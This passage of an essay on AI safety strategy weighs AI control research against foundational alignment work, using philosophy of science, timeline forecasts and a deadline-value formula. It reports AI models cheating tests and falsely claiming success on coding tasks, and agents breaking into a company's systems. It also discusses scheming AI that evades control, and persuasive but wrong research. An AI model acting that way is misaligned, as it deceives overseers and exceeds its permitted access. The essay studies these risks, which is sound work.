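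But Kuhn meant his advice only for fields that already have a good theory. He called the others proto-sciences, including chemistry before the middle of the eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his own time. He did not claim to know how to turn them into sciences. He said that social scientists had badly misunderstood him if they hoped to do it by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles. He thought the best strategy for such fields was constant criticism, the method of his opponent Karl Popper. He wrote that maturity comes most surely "to those who know how to wait", which does not help researchers working under short timelines.

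He also listed four conditions for maturity, and control meets perhaps two of them. First, practitioners have to make concrete predictions, as control researchers do when they state that a certain model could not defeat certain safeguards. Second, improving the predictions has to be difficult enough to demand real talent, which seems true of control. Third, the predictions have to succeed consistently for some interesting class of cases. Control probably fails this condition, since the UK AI Security Institute describes control measures as largely untested against a capable model attempting harm. Fourth, the methods need a theory that justifies them, explains why they succeed only up to a point, and suggests how to improve them. Control has a rationale, but no theory that would let an evaluator work out how far to discount a reassuring result.

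The four tests therefore support the modest claim that people who know what would count as an answer, and have the means to look for it, will probably get further in a few years than people who lack both. The tests can't show that control is a normal science, but the claim seems true of young fields as well as mature ones.

### Popper's objection and Shimi's

Popper disliked normal science even where it was mature. In "Normal Science and its Dangers", in the same collection, he agreed that Kuhn's normal scientist exists and said that one ought to feel sorry for him. This scientist has learned a technique without asking for the reasons behind it. He reminded Popper of engineering students a friend had complained about in the early 1930s, who wanted only facts they could apply with a good conscience and were uneasy with disputed hypotheses. Popper thought that if this attitude became normal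 it would endanger science and even civilisation. He also disputed Kuhn's history, arguing that rival theories of matter had competed fruitfully since antiquity without any one dominating the field.

Similarly, a new recruit to control could learn to run evaluations competently and never ask whether the results carry over to a model that is really scheming.

Schindler defends normal science against Popper by arguing that it was never dogmatic. He notes that Kuhn's book never applies the word "dogmatism" or related words to normal science. On Schindler's reading, scientists stick with a paradigm because the evidence supports it well and nobody has a better one, and they tolerate its flaws because every paradigm has some. This argument defends Newtonian mechanics better than it defends control, which does not yet have that kind of support. Popper's objection therefore has more force against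 control than against the physics he was discussing.

Control researchers spend much of their time trying to break their own safeguards, which Popper would have approved of. But most of this criticism takes for granted that their tests resemble real conditions, and that is the assumption that most needs criticism. Popper also allowed for some stubbornness, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are. For that reason, persisting with control for a few years seems reasonable, provided that somebody is also challenging the assumption.

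Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment researchers produce knowledge, has a different worry. He thinks the two obvious ways to give alignment a single paradigm early are both mistakes. One is to organise the field around a deep concept such as agency, in the hope that understanding it will make alignment easy. But a field's first paradigm rarely suits the questions that later turn out to be fundamental, and moving to the next one takes decades at best. The other is to fix in advance which AI systems and what kind of good behaviour the field will study, and to do all the research within those assumptions. Researchers would then make progress without knowing whether it brought them closer to anything they wanted.

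Shimi's first warning counts against staking everything on foundational questions when timelines may be short. The second counts against treating control as the whole field, since control fixes both which systems it covers (early transformatively useful ones) and what good behaviour means (causing no catastrophe). Shimi accepts that some researchers will work within assumptions like these, as long as others work within different ones and somebody keeps examining the assumptions themselves. Kuhn also gives a reason for such variety, which is that when even the most careful judgement may be wrong, a group can hedge against error only if its members decide differently.

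Some readers told Shimi that they knew of nobody who wanted to rush alignment into a paradigm. They may have been right, but a field can narrow without anyone arguing that it should. A student entering the field in 2026 could easily mistake Redwood's restriction for a definition of the problem.

### When outsiders should be among the judges

Kuhn's tests assume that experts should both choose the problems and judge the answers. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) reject this for a class of problems they call "post-normal", in which facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. The dispute over advanced AI fits this description very well.

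They sort problems by how uncertain the system is and how much depends on the decision. If both are low, ordinary expertise is enough. As either rises, people need the skill and judgement of a professional consultant, and when either is very high, the problem is post-normal. Funtowicz (2021) uses sea-level rise as an example. The causes are highly uncertain, people disagree about what to save and what to sacrifice, and time to decide is running out. In such cases he calls normal science "still necessary, but no longer sufficient".

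The practical difference is who judges. Funtowicz and Ravetz want an "extended peer community" that includes everyone with a stake in the issue. This is partly for fairness, but Funtowicz also argues that it improves the science. People who live with a problem may know which data are reliable and have facts that experts lack. Self-interest biases them, but experts are biased too. The STEPS Centre's *Post-normal pandemics* applies the idea to COVID-19 and concludes that an emergency calls for more public deliberation. It does not expect scientists to all give the same advice, and it looks for robustness mainly in the policy rather than in the knowledge behind it.

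On this view, control's poor result on Kuhn's test about judges isn't a defect. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the engineers there know things about the breach that no laboratory exercise would have taught them. It would be odd to exclude them from judging safeguards because they don't publish papers on control.

Post-normal science is much less help to a researcher choosing what to study. A broad assembly of citizens might well ask for AI systems with verified goals, and would have every right to, but that would not make the problem more solvable. Consultation also takes time, and if Kuhn's argument is right, researchers who must satisfy several audiences with different standards will solve problems more slowly. Funtowicz himself describes post-normal science as a complement to traditional research, not a replacement.

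The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they apply to different decisions. Kuhn's tests help a researcher choose a problem, while wider judgement matters when a company or government decides whether to rely on the result. Suppose an evaluation gives a 1% chance of catastrophe from a model, and using the model would greatly speed up safety research. Control researchers are the right people to ask whether that estimate is sound, but they have no special authority on whether everyone else should accept the risk.

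Funtowicz also recommends reporting such figures using NUSAP, named after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Redwood's estimate of the real risk behind a reassuring evaluation can be reported this way. The numeral and spread are 5 to 20, and the unit is the percentage chance of catastrophe if the model is scheming. The assessment adds that this is a guess, and the pedigree adds that two researchers made it before anyone had a capable schemer to check it against.

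## Count the deadline: how arrival dates change a problem's value

AI safety researchers could lose nearly everything by being slow, because an answer that comes after the systems it was meant for may be worth nothing. By contrast, the scientists who took about sixty years to reconcile the moon's motion with Newton's laws lost little by the delay. When AI safety researchers choose a problem, they therefore need a forecast of how long they have, as well as estimates of the problem's size and the odds of solving it. Forecasters in late 2026 disagree by decades about how much time is left.

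### How far the forecasts differ

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, is near the early end of the range. Its members Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August 2026. One milestone they forecast is the automated coder, which they define as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

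Anyone can do a simple version of their favourite method by hand. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI already makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that a company will have an automated coder when AI makes its coding twenty times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028. But Kokotajlo also thinks today's gain could be as low as about 4%, which would move the date to spring 2030 if his other guesses stayed the same.

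The full model is more elaborate, and all three methods the group tried gave Kokotajlo basically the same answer. Halstead is more cautious, giving a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so the dates would be later if a government intervened.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports April and May results from its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050, with a one in four chance of it by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

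In late October 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed November 2030 as the median date for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. An automated coder only has to replace programmers. AGI, as the institute defines it, has to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel then has to agree that it exists. A company could have an automated coder many years before anyone has AGI in this sense.

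Track records give some reason to move the panel's dates earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures this, had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

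However, this does not show how much earlier. Someone can underestimate progress on software tests and still be right that such tests are weak evidence of whether AI could run a hospital. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Most of the prominent forecast changes this autumn have been towards earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate from 3–5 years to 2–3, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligence may arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's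 latest estimate. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

A small Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October found even less agreement, including on whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough.

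### Why a single date misleads

The AI Futures Project's forecasts shifted enough within a year to disrupt plans built around its headline date. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, rather than 2027, and had put superintelligence in 2034. About three months later, Kokotajlo moved his own median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. More evidence has not brought the forecasters closer to agreement, either. A reader of the August update pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland were still about as far apart as before, and one of them replied that this was somewhat concerning.

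Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should stop arguing about whether timelines are short or long and accept that they are broad. He uses Kokotajlo's published distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

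Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he couldn't rule out nine months. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of that interview, lists keeping the central estimate and discarding the error bars as a common error.

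Researchers also have to forecast the right event. Control has to be ready for early transformatively useful AI, which might well include an automated coder. A theory of AI goals could still be in time if it arrives shortly before AI becomes too capable to control. Metaculus users expect about 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, with a range from 8 months to almost ten years. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought it reasonably likely that the period in which control is most useful would last only six months or a year. If so, control researchers and those working on a theory of AI goals have nearly the same deadline.

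### A formula with the deadline in it

A simple formula shows how much the date matters:

value = p × V × [S + h × (1 − S)]

Here p is the chance that the work succeeds if the researchers have time to finish it, and V is the value of success. S is the chance that they finish before the deadline. If they don't, AI has to finish the work, and h is the share of V that remains. When h is zero, unfinished work is worthless, and when h is one, the deadline makes no difference.

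Suppose a researcher is choosing between a one-year project and an eight-year project, with invented numbers for both. The one-year project has an even chance of success (p = 0.5), will very probably finish in time (S = 0.9) and is worth nothing if it doesn't (h = 0). On average it produces 0.45 of the value of success. The eight-year project has a p of 0.2 and, if its S is 0.4 and its h is zero, produces only 0.08. Its success would then have to be worth 5.6 times as much as the one-year project's for the two to be equally good.

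The table shows how many times as valuable success on the long project has to be under other assumptions.

| Share of value kept if AI must finish the long project (h) | Long project has a 40% chance of finishing in time | Long project has a 10% chance of finishing in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| 0.25 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

With a 40% chance of finishing in time, raising h from zero to 0.25 lowers the requirement only from 5.6 to 4.1. With a 10% chance, the same change lowers it from 22.5 to 6.9. So a rough estimate of h is enough only for people who expect a late deadline.

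Suppose, again with invented numbers, that foundational questions account for six times as much danger as the problem control researchers chose. Then the eight-year project is slightly better if its chance of finishing is 40%, and worse in every case if that chance is 10%. Two researchers could agree about the size of both problems and the odds of solving them, and still choose differently because one expects AI sooner.

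Real forecasts produce differences at least this large. An eight-year project that starts in late 2026 ends in late 2034. On Halstead's figures, it has about a 20% chance of finishing before an automated coder exists, so if h is zero, it has to be worth about 11 times as much as the one-year project. The institute's experts give AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, counting the possibility that it never comes this century. On their figures, the long project has at least an 80% chance of finishing in time, so it only has to be worth 2.8 times as much.

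The formula slightly overvalues short projects, because it counts a result as fully useful even if transformative AI arrives long after the project ends. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies may be different and the technology quite different. Nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model. A safeguard designed for the models of 2027 could be obsolete by 2035.

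Suppose the results of the one-year project go out of date after eight years. If the long project has a 40% chance of finishing in time, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives after the short project ends but before the long one does. The short project is useful only in those cases, so its average value falls from 0.45 to 0.25, and the long project has to be worth only 3.1 times as much instead of 5.6. If the long project has a 10% chance of finishing in time, the requirement falls only from 22.5 to 20. Obsolescence is therefore mainly a problem for people who work on control while expecting a late deadline.

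### What unfinished theory is worth

Hobbhahn's view that starting with fundamentals is too risky makes most sense if h is close to zero. Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025) argues that h is not close to zero.

Nesov argues that when AI systems can do alignment research, somebody will have to tell them what to work on. People can point them towards an existing research programme, even if it is hopelessly incomplete. If nobody has started one, people will have to rely much more on the AI's judgement of what matters. The better people already understand the subject, the better they can direct the AI, so partial progress is worth making in the years or months before such systems arrive. He thinks this applies especially to decision theory and the foundations of agency. AI control and the study of language models' inner workings have more plausible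 uses in the short term.

The argument is attractive because it works even for someone certain that AI will arrive soon, but it shows only that h is above zero. Unless h is one, short timelines still reduce the value of long-horizon research, and Nesov gives no figure for how much. One commenter suggested a more accurate title, roughly that under short timelines the value of long-horizon research is in prompting future AIs.

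Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, did offer one, saying that short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. If AI is certain to arrive before the work is finished, S is zero and the bracket in the formula equals h, so his discount means an h of 0.1. That is a guess, but it changes the result a great deal. In the example with a 10% chance of finishing in time, the long project has to be worth 11.8 times as much if h is 0.1, compared with 6.9 times if h is 0.25.

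He also doubted that current research on the foundations of agency is heading in the right direction, and feared that passing it on could entrench bad ideas, which would make h negative. He suspected motivated reasoning too, since theorists would welcome an argument that their work still matters. Theorists do have that incentive, but control researchers have just as much reason to welcome the opposite conclusion.

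A third commenter, Jurkovic, asked who would choose to finish the work. A company's leaders would have to assign their AI systems to it, or the systems would have to choose it themselves and be allowed to do it. So h is the chance that somebody takes up the work, multiplied by the share of its value that survives if they do. If a half-finished theory has a one in five chance of being taken up, and would then keep half its value, h is 0.1.

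Jurkovic concluded that theorists should make their work credible to the companies, position themselves to supervise AI researchers, and postpone engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering take less work. A theorist who follows this advice will do rather different work from one who expects humans to finish the theory.

Another commenter replied that company leaders would matter much less than that. Several companies compete, and as long as one of them sells something close to its best model, outsiders can use it for whatever they like. Others doubted that this would last. Companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling models that are too useful for hacking. And once progress is fast enough, a model three months behind the best might trail it by as much as GPT-2 trailed GPT-4.

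I find Jurkovic's concern harder to dismiss, because companies already have commercial reasons to monitor their agents but no comparable reason to finish a theory of agency.

Control researchers should care about h too, because part of control's value is that it raises the h of other projects. If control works, people will be able to get some research out of AI systems they don't trust, which makes those systems more likely to finish work that people started. This benefit is small if nobody has started the other projects, or if people can't tell whether the AI's work is any good.

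### When success is worth more

So far we have treated V as the same no matter when AI arrives. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They define leverage as a strategy's expected impact if AI arrives at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that time is. People often say that leverage is highest if AI comes soon, because the danger is greater and few others will have prepared.

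MacAskill and Taylor compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a current American company probably achieves this, progress then speeds up sharply, and governments have barely adapted. By 2035, China may lead, and AI will have had a decade to spread through the economy. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and people will probably have more time to use roughly human-level AI before much stronger AI arrives.

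Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is likely to be good. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chances of avoiding several other ways the future could go badly, such as a tiny group seizing all power, and multiplied them. Taylor got 0.21 for the 2027 scenario and 0.27 for the 2035 scenario, while MacAskill got 0.044 and 0.068. Taylor's estimates are four to five times higher, but both are better for 2035, by 29% for Taylor and 54% for MacAskill, which they summarise as 30–50%. The 2027 scenario scores lower mainly because they consider extreme concentration of power more likely in it.

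Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to reduce it by up to about one and a half points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. If she also thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035, she would need a reduction of about three points.

The result may differ from person to person. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who know the subject well and can start immediately can probably reduce the risk enough on short timelines to make up the difference. Funders probably can't, because there isn't time to train people and set up organisations that could spend tens of billions of dollars well. If AI arrives later, funders may also be able to hire AI researchers in large numbers. Effective altruism, a movement that supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make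 it two to six times as large.

MacAskill and Taylor don't trust the numbers much. They write that the 2027 scenario could easily have come out ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day. A difference of 30–50% is also small compared with the disagreement about h, which can change the value of a long project several times over. Their point that V depends on the date is more durable than the estimates.

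Short timelines favour control because researchers can finish the work in time, but they may also make control less useful. MacAskill and Taylor expect the most viable defences against takeover to rely on weaker, trusted models that constrain stronger ones. They expect these defences to be less effective when capabilities rise quickly, as they probably would on short timelines. Fast progress would also leave little time to use controlled AI before superintelligence. If fast progress reduced the one-year project's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, an eight-year project with a 10% chance of finishing in time would have to be worth 13.5 times as much, not 22.5, assuming h is zero.

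### Two mistakes in counting

One reply to Nesov complained that people treat the outcome they think most likely as effectively certain, and so undervalue research that would be very useful in other outcomes. Ord shows how much this leaves out by dividing Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms. In that forecast, transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later than that.

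The most likely term runs from 2029 to 2033, and an eight-year project would end midway through the next one. On Kokotajlo's figures, the project has a 24% to 37% chance of finishing in time, though someone who plans only for the most likely term will give it no chance. At those odds, with h at zero and the other invented numbers as before, the project has to be worth six to nine times as much as the short one. That is a high bar, but some projects might meet it.

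Ord gives his own career as an example. He used to think there wasn't time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now thinks he overrated this argument. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, which leaves the book with 80% of its value.

People can also go wrong by choosing whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Mowshowitz's test for plans guards against both errors. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

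The other mistake is to count the deadline twice. It belongs in S, but it is easy to include it in p as well. Suppose a theorist thinks she has a 20% chance of success given eight years, but lowers it to 5% because AI may arrive first, and then sets S at 0.1 for the same reason. With h at zero, her project now has to be worth 90 times as much as the short one, when the correct figure is 22.5.

Charbel-Raphaël's discount could lead to the same mistake. One of his reasons for it is that time spent on theory is time not spent on more immediate safety work. Anyone who compares the two projects has already counted that lost time, so it should not reduce h as well.

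Rules of thumb can hide the error of counting neglectedness twice. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He finds the reasons to focus on early dates a bit stronger than the reasons to focus on later ones, partly because fewer people will have had the chance to help, and partly because switching from a short plan to a long one is easier than the reverse. He grants that in theory people should weigh their impact across all dates by likelihood. Anyone who uses his shortcut has already given early arrival extra weight for being neglected, and should not add another bonus to control because so few people are ready.

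## Trace the deferred questions: who will answer them, and can the answers be checked?

Control researchers depend on AI to finish their work even more than theorists do, because they leave the hardest questions in AI safety for later. The two largest are how to align a superintelligence and how to verify that it is aligned. Defenders of control mostly expect the controlled AI systems to do much of the work of answering these questions.

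One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* proposed a modest version of this. Researchers would use a controlled AI to speed up research programmes they already understand, such as interpreting what happens inside neural networks, rather than ask it to solve alignment and then do what it says. This fits Nesov's advice to start long projects now so that AI has something to continue.

Another reader replied that this asks too little of the AI. Suppose transformative AI arrives in five years and superintelligence five years after that. Hardly anyone in the field thinks that people working without AI will know how to align a superintelligence by then. If anybody does know in ten years, AI systems will very probably have supplied some of the new ideas. Interpreting neural networks is hardly a narrower task than solving alignment. On short timelines, then, control achieves its full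 benefit only if people can get original research out of AI they don't trust and can recognise which of that research is good.

A third reader suggested that controlled AI systems might do the less demanding job of producing convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous. People who believed the evidence would be more cautious. That would postpone the deferred questions again, but it's easier to check a demonstration that something can go wrong than an argument that nothing will.

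### Wentworth's case: slop without scheming

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published his criticism of control in January 2025. He begins with a deliberately simple picture in which early transformative AI, roughly as capable as a person, is followed by superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence will very probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

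If that is right, most of the danger lies in the second stage. Early AI matters mainly because people might use it to solve the problems of superintelligence, and the most likely disaster is that it fails to solve them but people think it has succeeded.

Wentworth describes how this might happen at an ordinary AI company. The alignment team asks its new AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces what he calls slop, output that looks right to its reviewers but isn't. The team can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life, and its members have little experience to judge it by because they have spent their careers on weaker systems. They approve the proposal, and the company goes ahead with it. The AI never schemes in this scenario, and control measures could work perfectly without changing the outcome.

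The obvious precautions do not help much in his account. The team could ask the AI to attack its own proposal, but arguments that sound good to these researchers are much easier to find than a real solution, so the AI will probably find those first. Somebody could also examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its research could still be wrong. The problem is worse in a more realistic picture with many stages, because each generation of AI has to get the next one to work on the right problem.

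He also doubts that control research would teach people anything useful about superintelligence. Suppose a future AI reasons at such length that its thoughts read like the records of a whole society. Nobody could review them all, and some part of that society would probably be discussing deception even if the AI as a whole were harmless. Readers might also learn little about the results from the words, just as a charity can talk constantly about poverty without reducing it.

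Wentworth accepts that early AI might have a 2% to 20% chance of scheming successfully, which would be an alarming risk in any other field. He considers it a small part of the total danger only because he is so pessimistic about what comes later. If the chance is 10% and superintelligence would be fatal in 90% of the remaining cases, early scheming makes up about a ninth of the total danger. Its share rises to more than a third if superintelligence would be fatal in 20% of those cases.

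One commenter objected that Wentworth's criticism isn't really about control. Three of the seven disaster variants Wentworth lists are failures of leadership, such as executives who never ask the alignment team for help, and the other four could ruin any kind of safety research. Wentworth granted that other fields share the problem to some extent, but he thought research could help even with bad leadership, because companies and regulators find it much easier to act well in a field that somebody understands deeply, such as electrical engineering. This is a fair defence of foundational research, though it doesn't show that anyone can reach that understanding in time.

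### What Shlegeris and Greenblatt answered

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable statement of control's main limitations, but it did not persuade him that control deserved only a small share of safety research. He thought that stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale was robustly good, and that sceptics bore some burden of showing that it was safe to ignore such behaviour.

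Shlegeris also clarified that control includes getting useful research out of an AI that is scheming, although Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler. His definition excludes getting useful research out of an AI that isn't scheming. He was keen for people to work on that too, but it means that control researchers leave the problem of ordinary slop to others.

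The discussion that followed shows why the two problems need different remedies. Shlegeris imagined asking an AI a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out. The AI might occasionally lie, but if people make it explain its reasoning and then ask again in different words, it has to invent two consistent explanations for the same wrong number. He thought even the mathematician John von Neumann would struggle to do that.

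Wentworth replied that a good liar would make the same natural mistake both times instead of picking a number at random. Or most experts might believe the same wrong answer, and the AI might have learned in training that people reward it for agreeing with them. It would then give consistent wrong answers without intending to deceive. One participant doubted that hard questions nearly always have such a natural mistake, and thought people could investigate the places where one seemed likely. Still, asking twice works much better against invented lies than against errors the AI shares with its reviewers.

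Greenblatt suggested that people could instead use controlled AI to help build AI systems that are trustworthy, wise and good enough at open-ended work to replace every human safety researcher, without being superintelligent. Those systems would then take over the research. He did not think people needed controlled AI to align a superintelligence. He was not sure that building the replacement systems would require new breakthroughs, and he did not think people needed new research programmes to improve their chances substantially.

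This is easier to verify, because people could compare such systems with human researchers, which they can't do with a superintelligence. The commenter Greenblatt was answering agreed that this made the prospects much better, but was still nervous about trusting an AI enough to stop monitoring it. The approaches that would give him enough confidence also had the most unanswered questions. The most extreme was running a copy of a human brain on a computer.

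About eight months later, Wentworth returned to the thread to correct the impression that he owed Shlegeris a reply. He expected scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite. They had identified this disagreement, but in Wentworth's view neither had argued seriously against the other's belief. He was content to leave it there, since not every debate is worth having, but anyone deciding whether to work on control still has to take a view on scheming.

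### Why alignment research is hard to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains more fully how the deferred questions might be answered. His intermediate goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Humans might still supervise it, so this goal requires less trust than Greenblatt's handover. Carlsmith argues that such AI can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the research AI.

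Apart from scheming, the main obstacle he sees is checking the work. People usually examine both the output and the process that produced it. For example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent something so elaborate. If Bob were far cleverer than she is, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Scientists likewise rely on their colleagues mostly trying to get things right.

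Control researchers give up much of this second kind of evidence when they assume the worst about an AI's motives. If the AI may be scheming, its good record on easy problems doesn't show that it will be honest on hard ones, so people have to judge its research on the merits alone. Carlsmith finds relying on research from scheming AI quite scary for this reason. Control therefore needs good methods for checking research more than most other plans do, even though Shlegeris's definition leaves part of the work on those methods outside the field.

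How hard the checking is depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score improves | Making a model less deceptive on a standard test |
| "Normal science" | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out whether a model fakes good behaviour during training |
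| "Conceptual research" | Think and argue about it | Working out what agency is, or whether all the evidence shows that an AI is safe |

His "normal science" is broader than Kuhn's and means roughly any research that people can test by experiment or formal proof. People have judged such work well but have done much worse in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where disagreements last for generations. Research on making AI more capable has plenty of metrics, and so does some alignment research, but the deferred questions are largely conceptual.

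In the UK AI Security Institute's *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They worry that, even if no AI is scheming, the plan would end in a compelling safety assessment that is badly wrong. The assessment depends on judgements that people make poorly, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Scientists have often made poor judgements of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light waves, and gave up the idea only after later experiments and a new theory. Alignment researchers can't count on a similar correction arriving before a company releases the AI.

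Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. If people train an AI by rewarding the research they approve of, the errors that survive will be the ones they tend to miss. Some will be errors that no person would make. An AI might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming and so alert the model it is testing. There will also be far more research to review. Current models already give grounds for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

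Correct papers can also mislead. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the next AI will scheme, and then read ten reassuring papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a thousand. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how AI systems think, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, which would lower the chance only to one in three. These figures are invented, but mistaking such papers for independent evidence is a real danger when copies of one AI write them all.

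### What AI has managed so far

AI agents have done very well on alignment problems that come with a score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and cheating at assigned tasks. For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small AI model, tried them, and shared the results. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one chip.

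The agents improved their scores on all ten. The best methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (cheating) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they did not let the agents copy good behaviour from a stronger model. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

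Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. But the researchers couldn't try an idea, see the score and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both differences and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

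A smaller experiment came closer to what control researchers hope for, because a weaker AI worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. These scores came from automated audits of the ten behaviours, so they don't measure everything the usual training is for.

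Other studies report similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that reduced flattery, political bias and vulnerability to some tricks for getting harmful answers from a model. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. All this work comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, but the teams behind the August study and *A3* have made their code available.

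Agents have done worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had succeeded in the August experiment. They handled the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews.

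Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. Companies have also released stronger models since, so agents may not stay this weak for long. For the deferred questions, it may matter more that the judges could recognise inadequate work. They had spent months on the same questions and had their own answers to compare it with. Nobody will be in that position when an AI proposes a way to align a superintelligence.

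### Why a good score says little about the rest

In the August experiment, the agents used the score to decide which of their attempts to keep, and the researchers used it to decide whether to believe the agents. An agent could have a hundred bad ideas and one good one, and lose only half an hour on each bad one. Without a score, the agents can improve only what reviewers think of the work, so the skill that produced a 96% improvement could go into producing slop.

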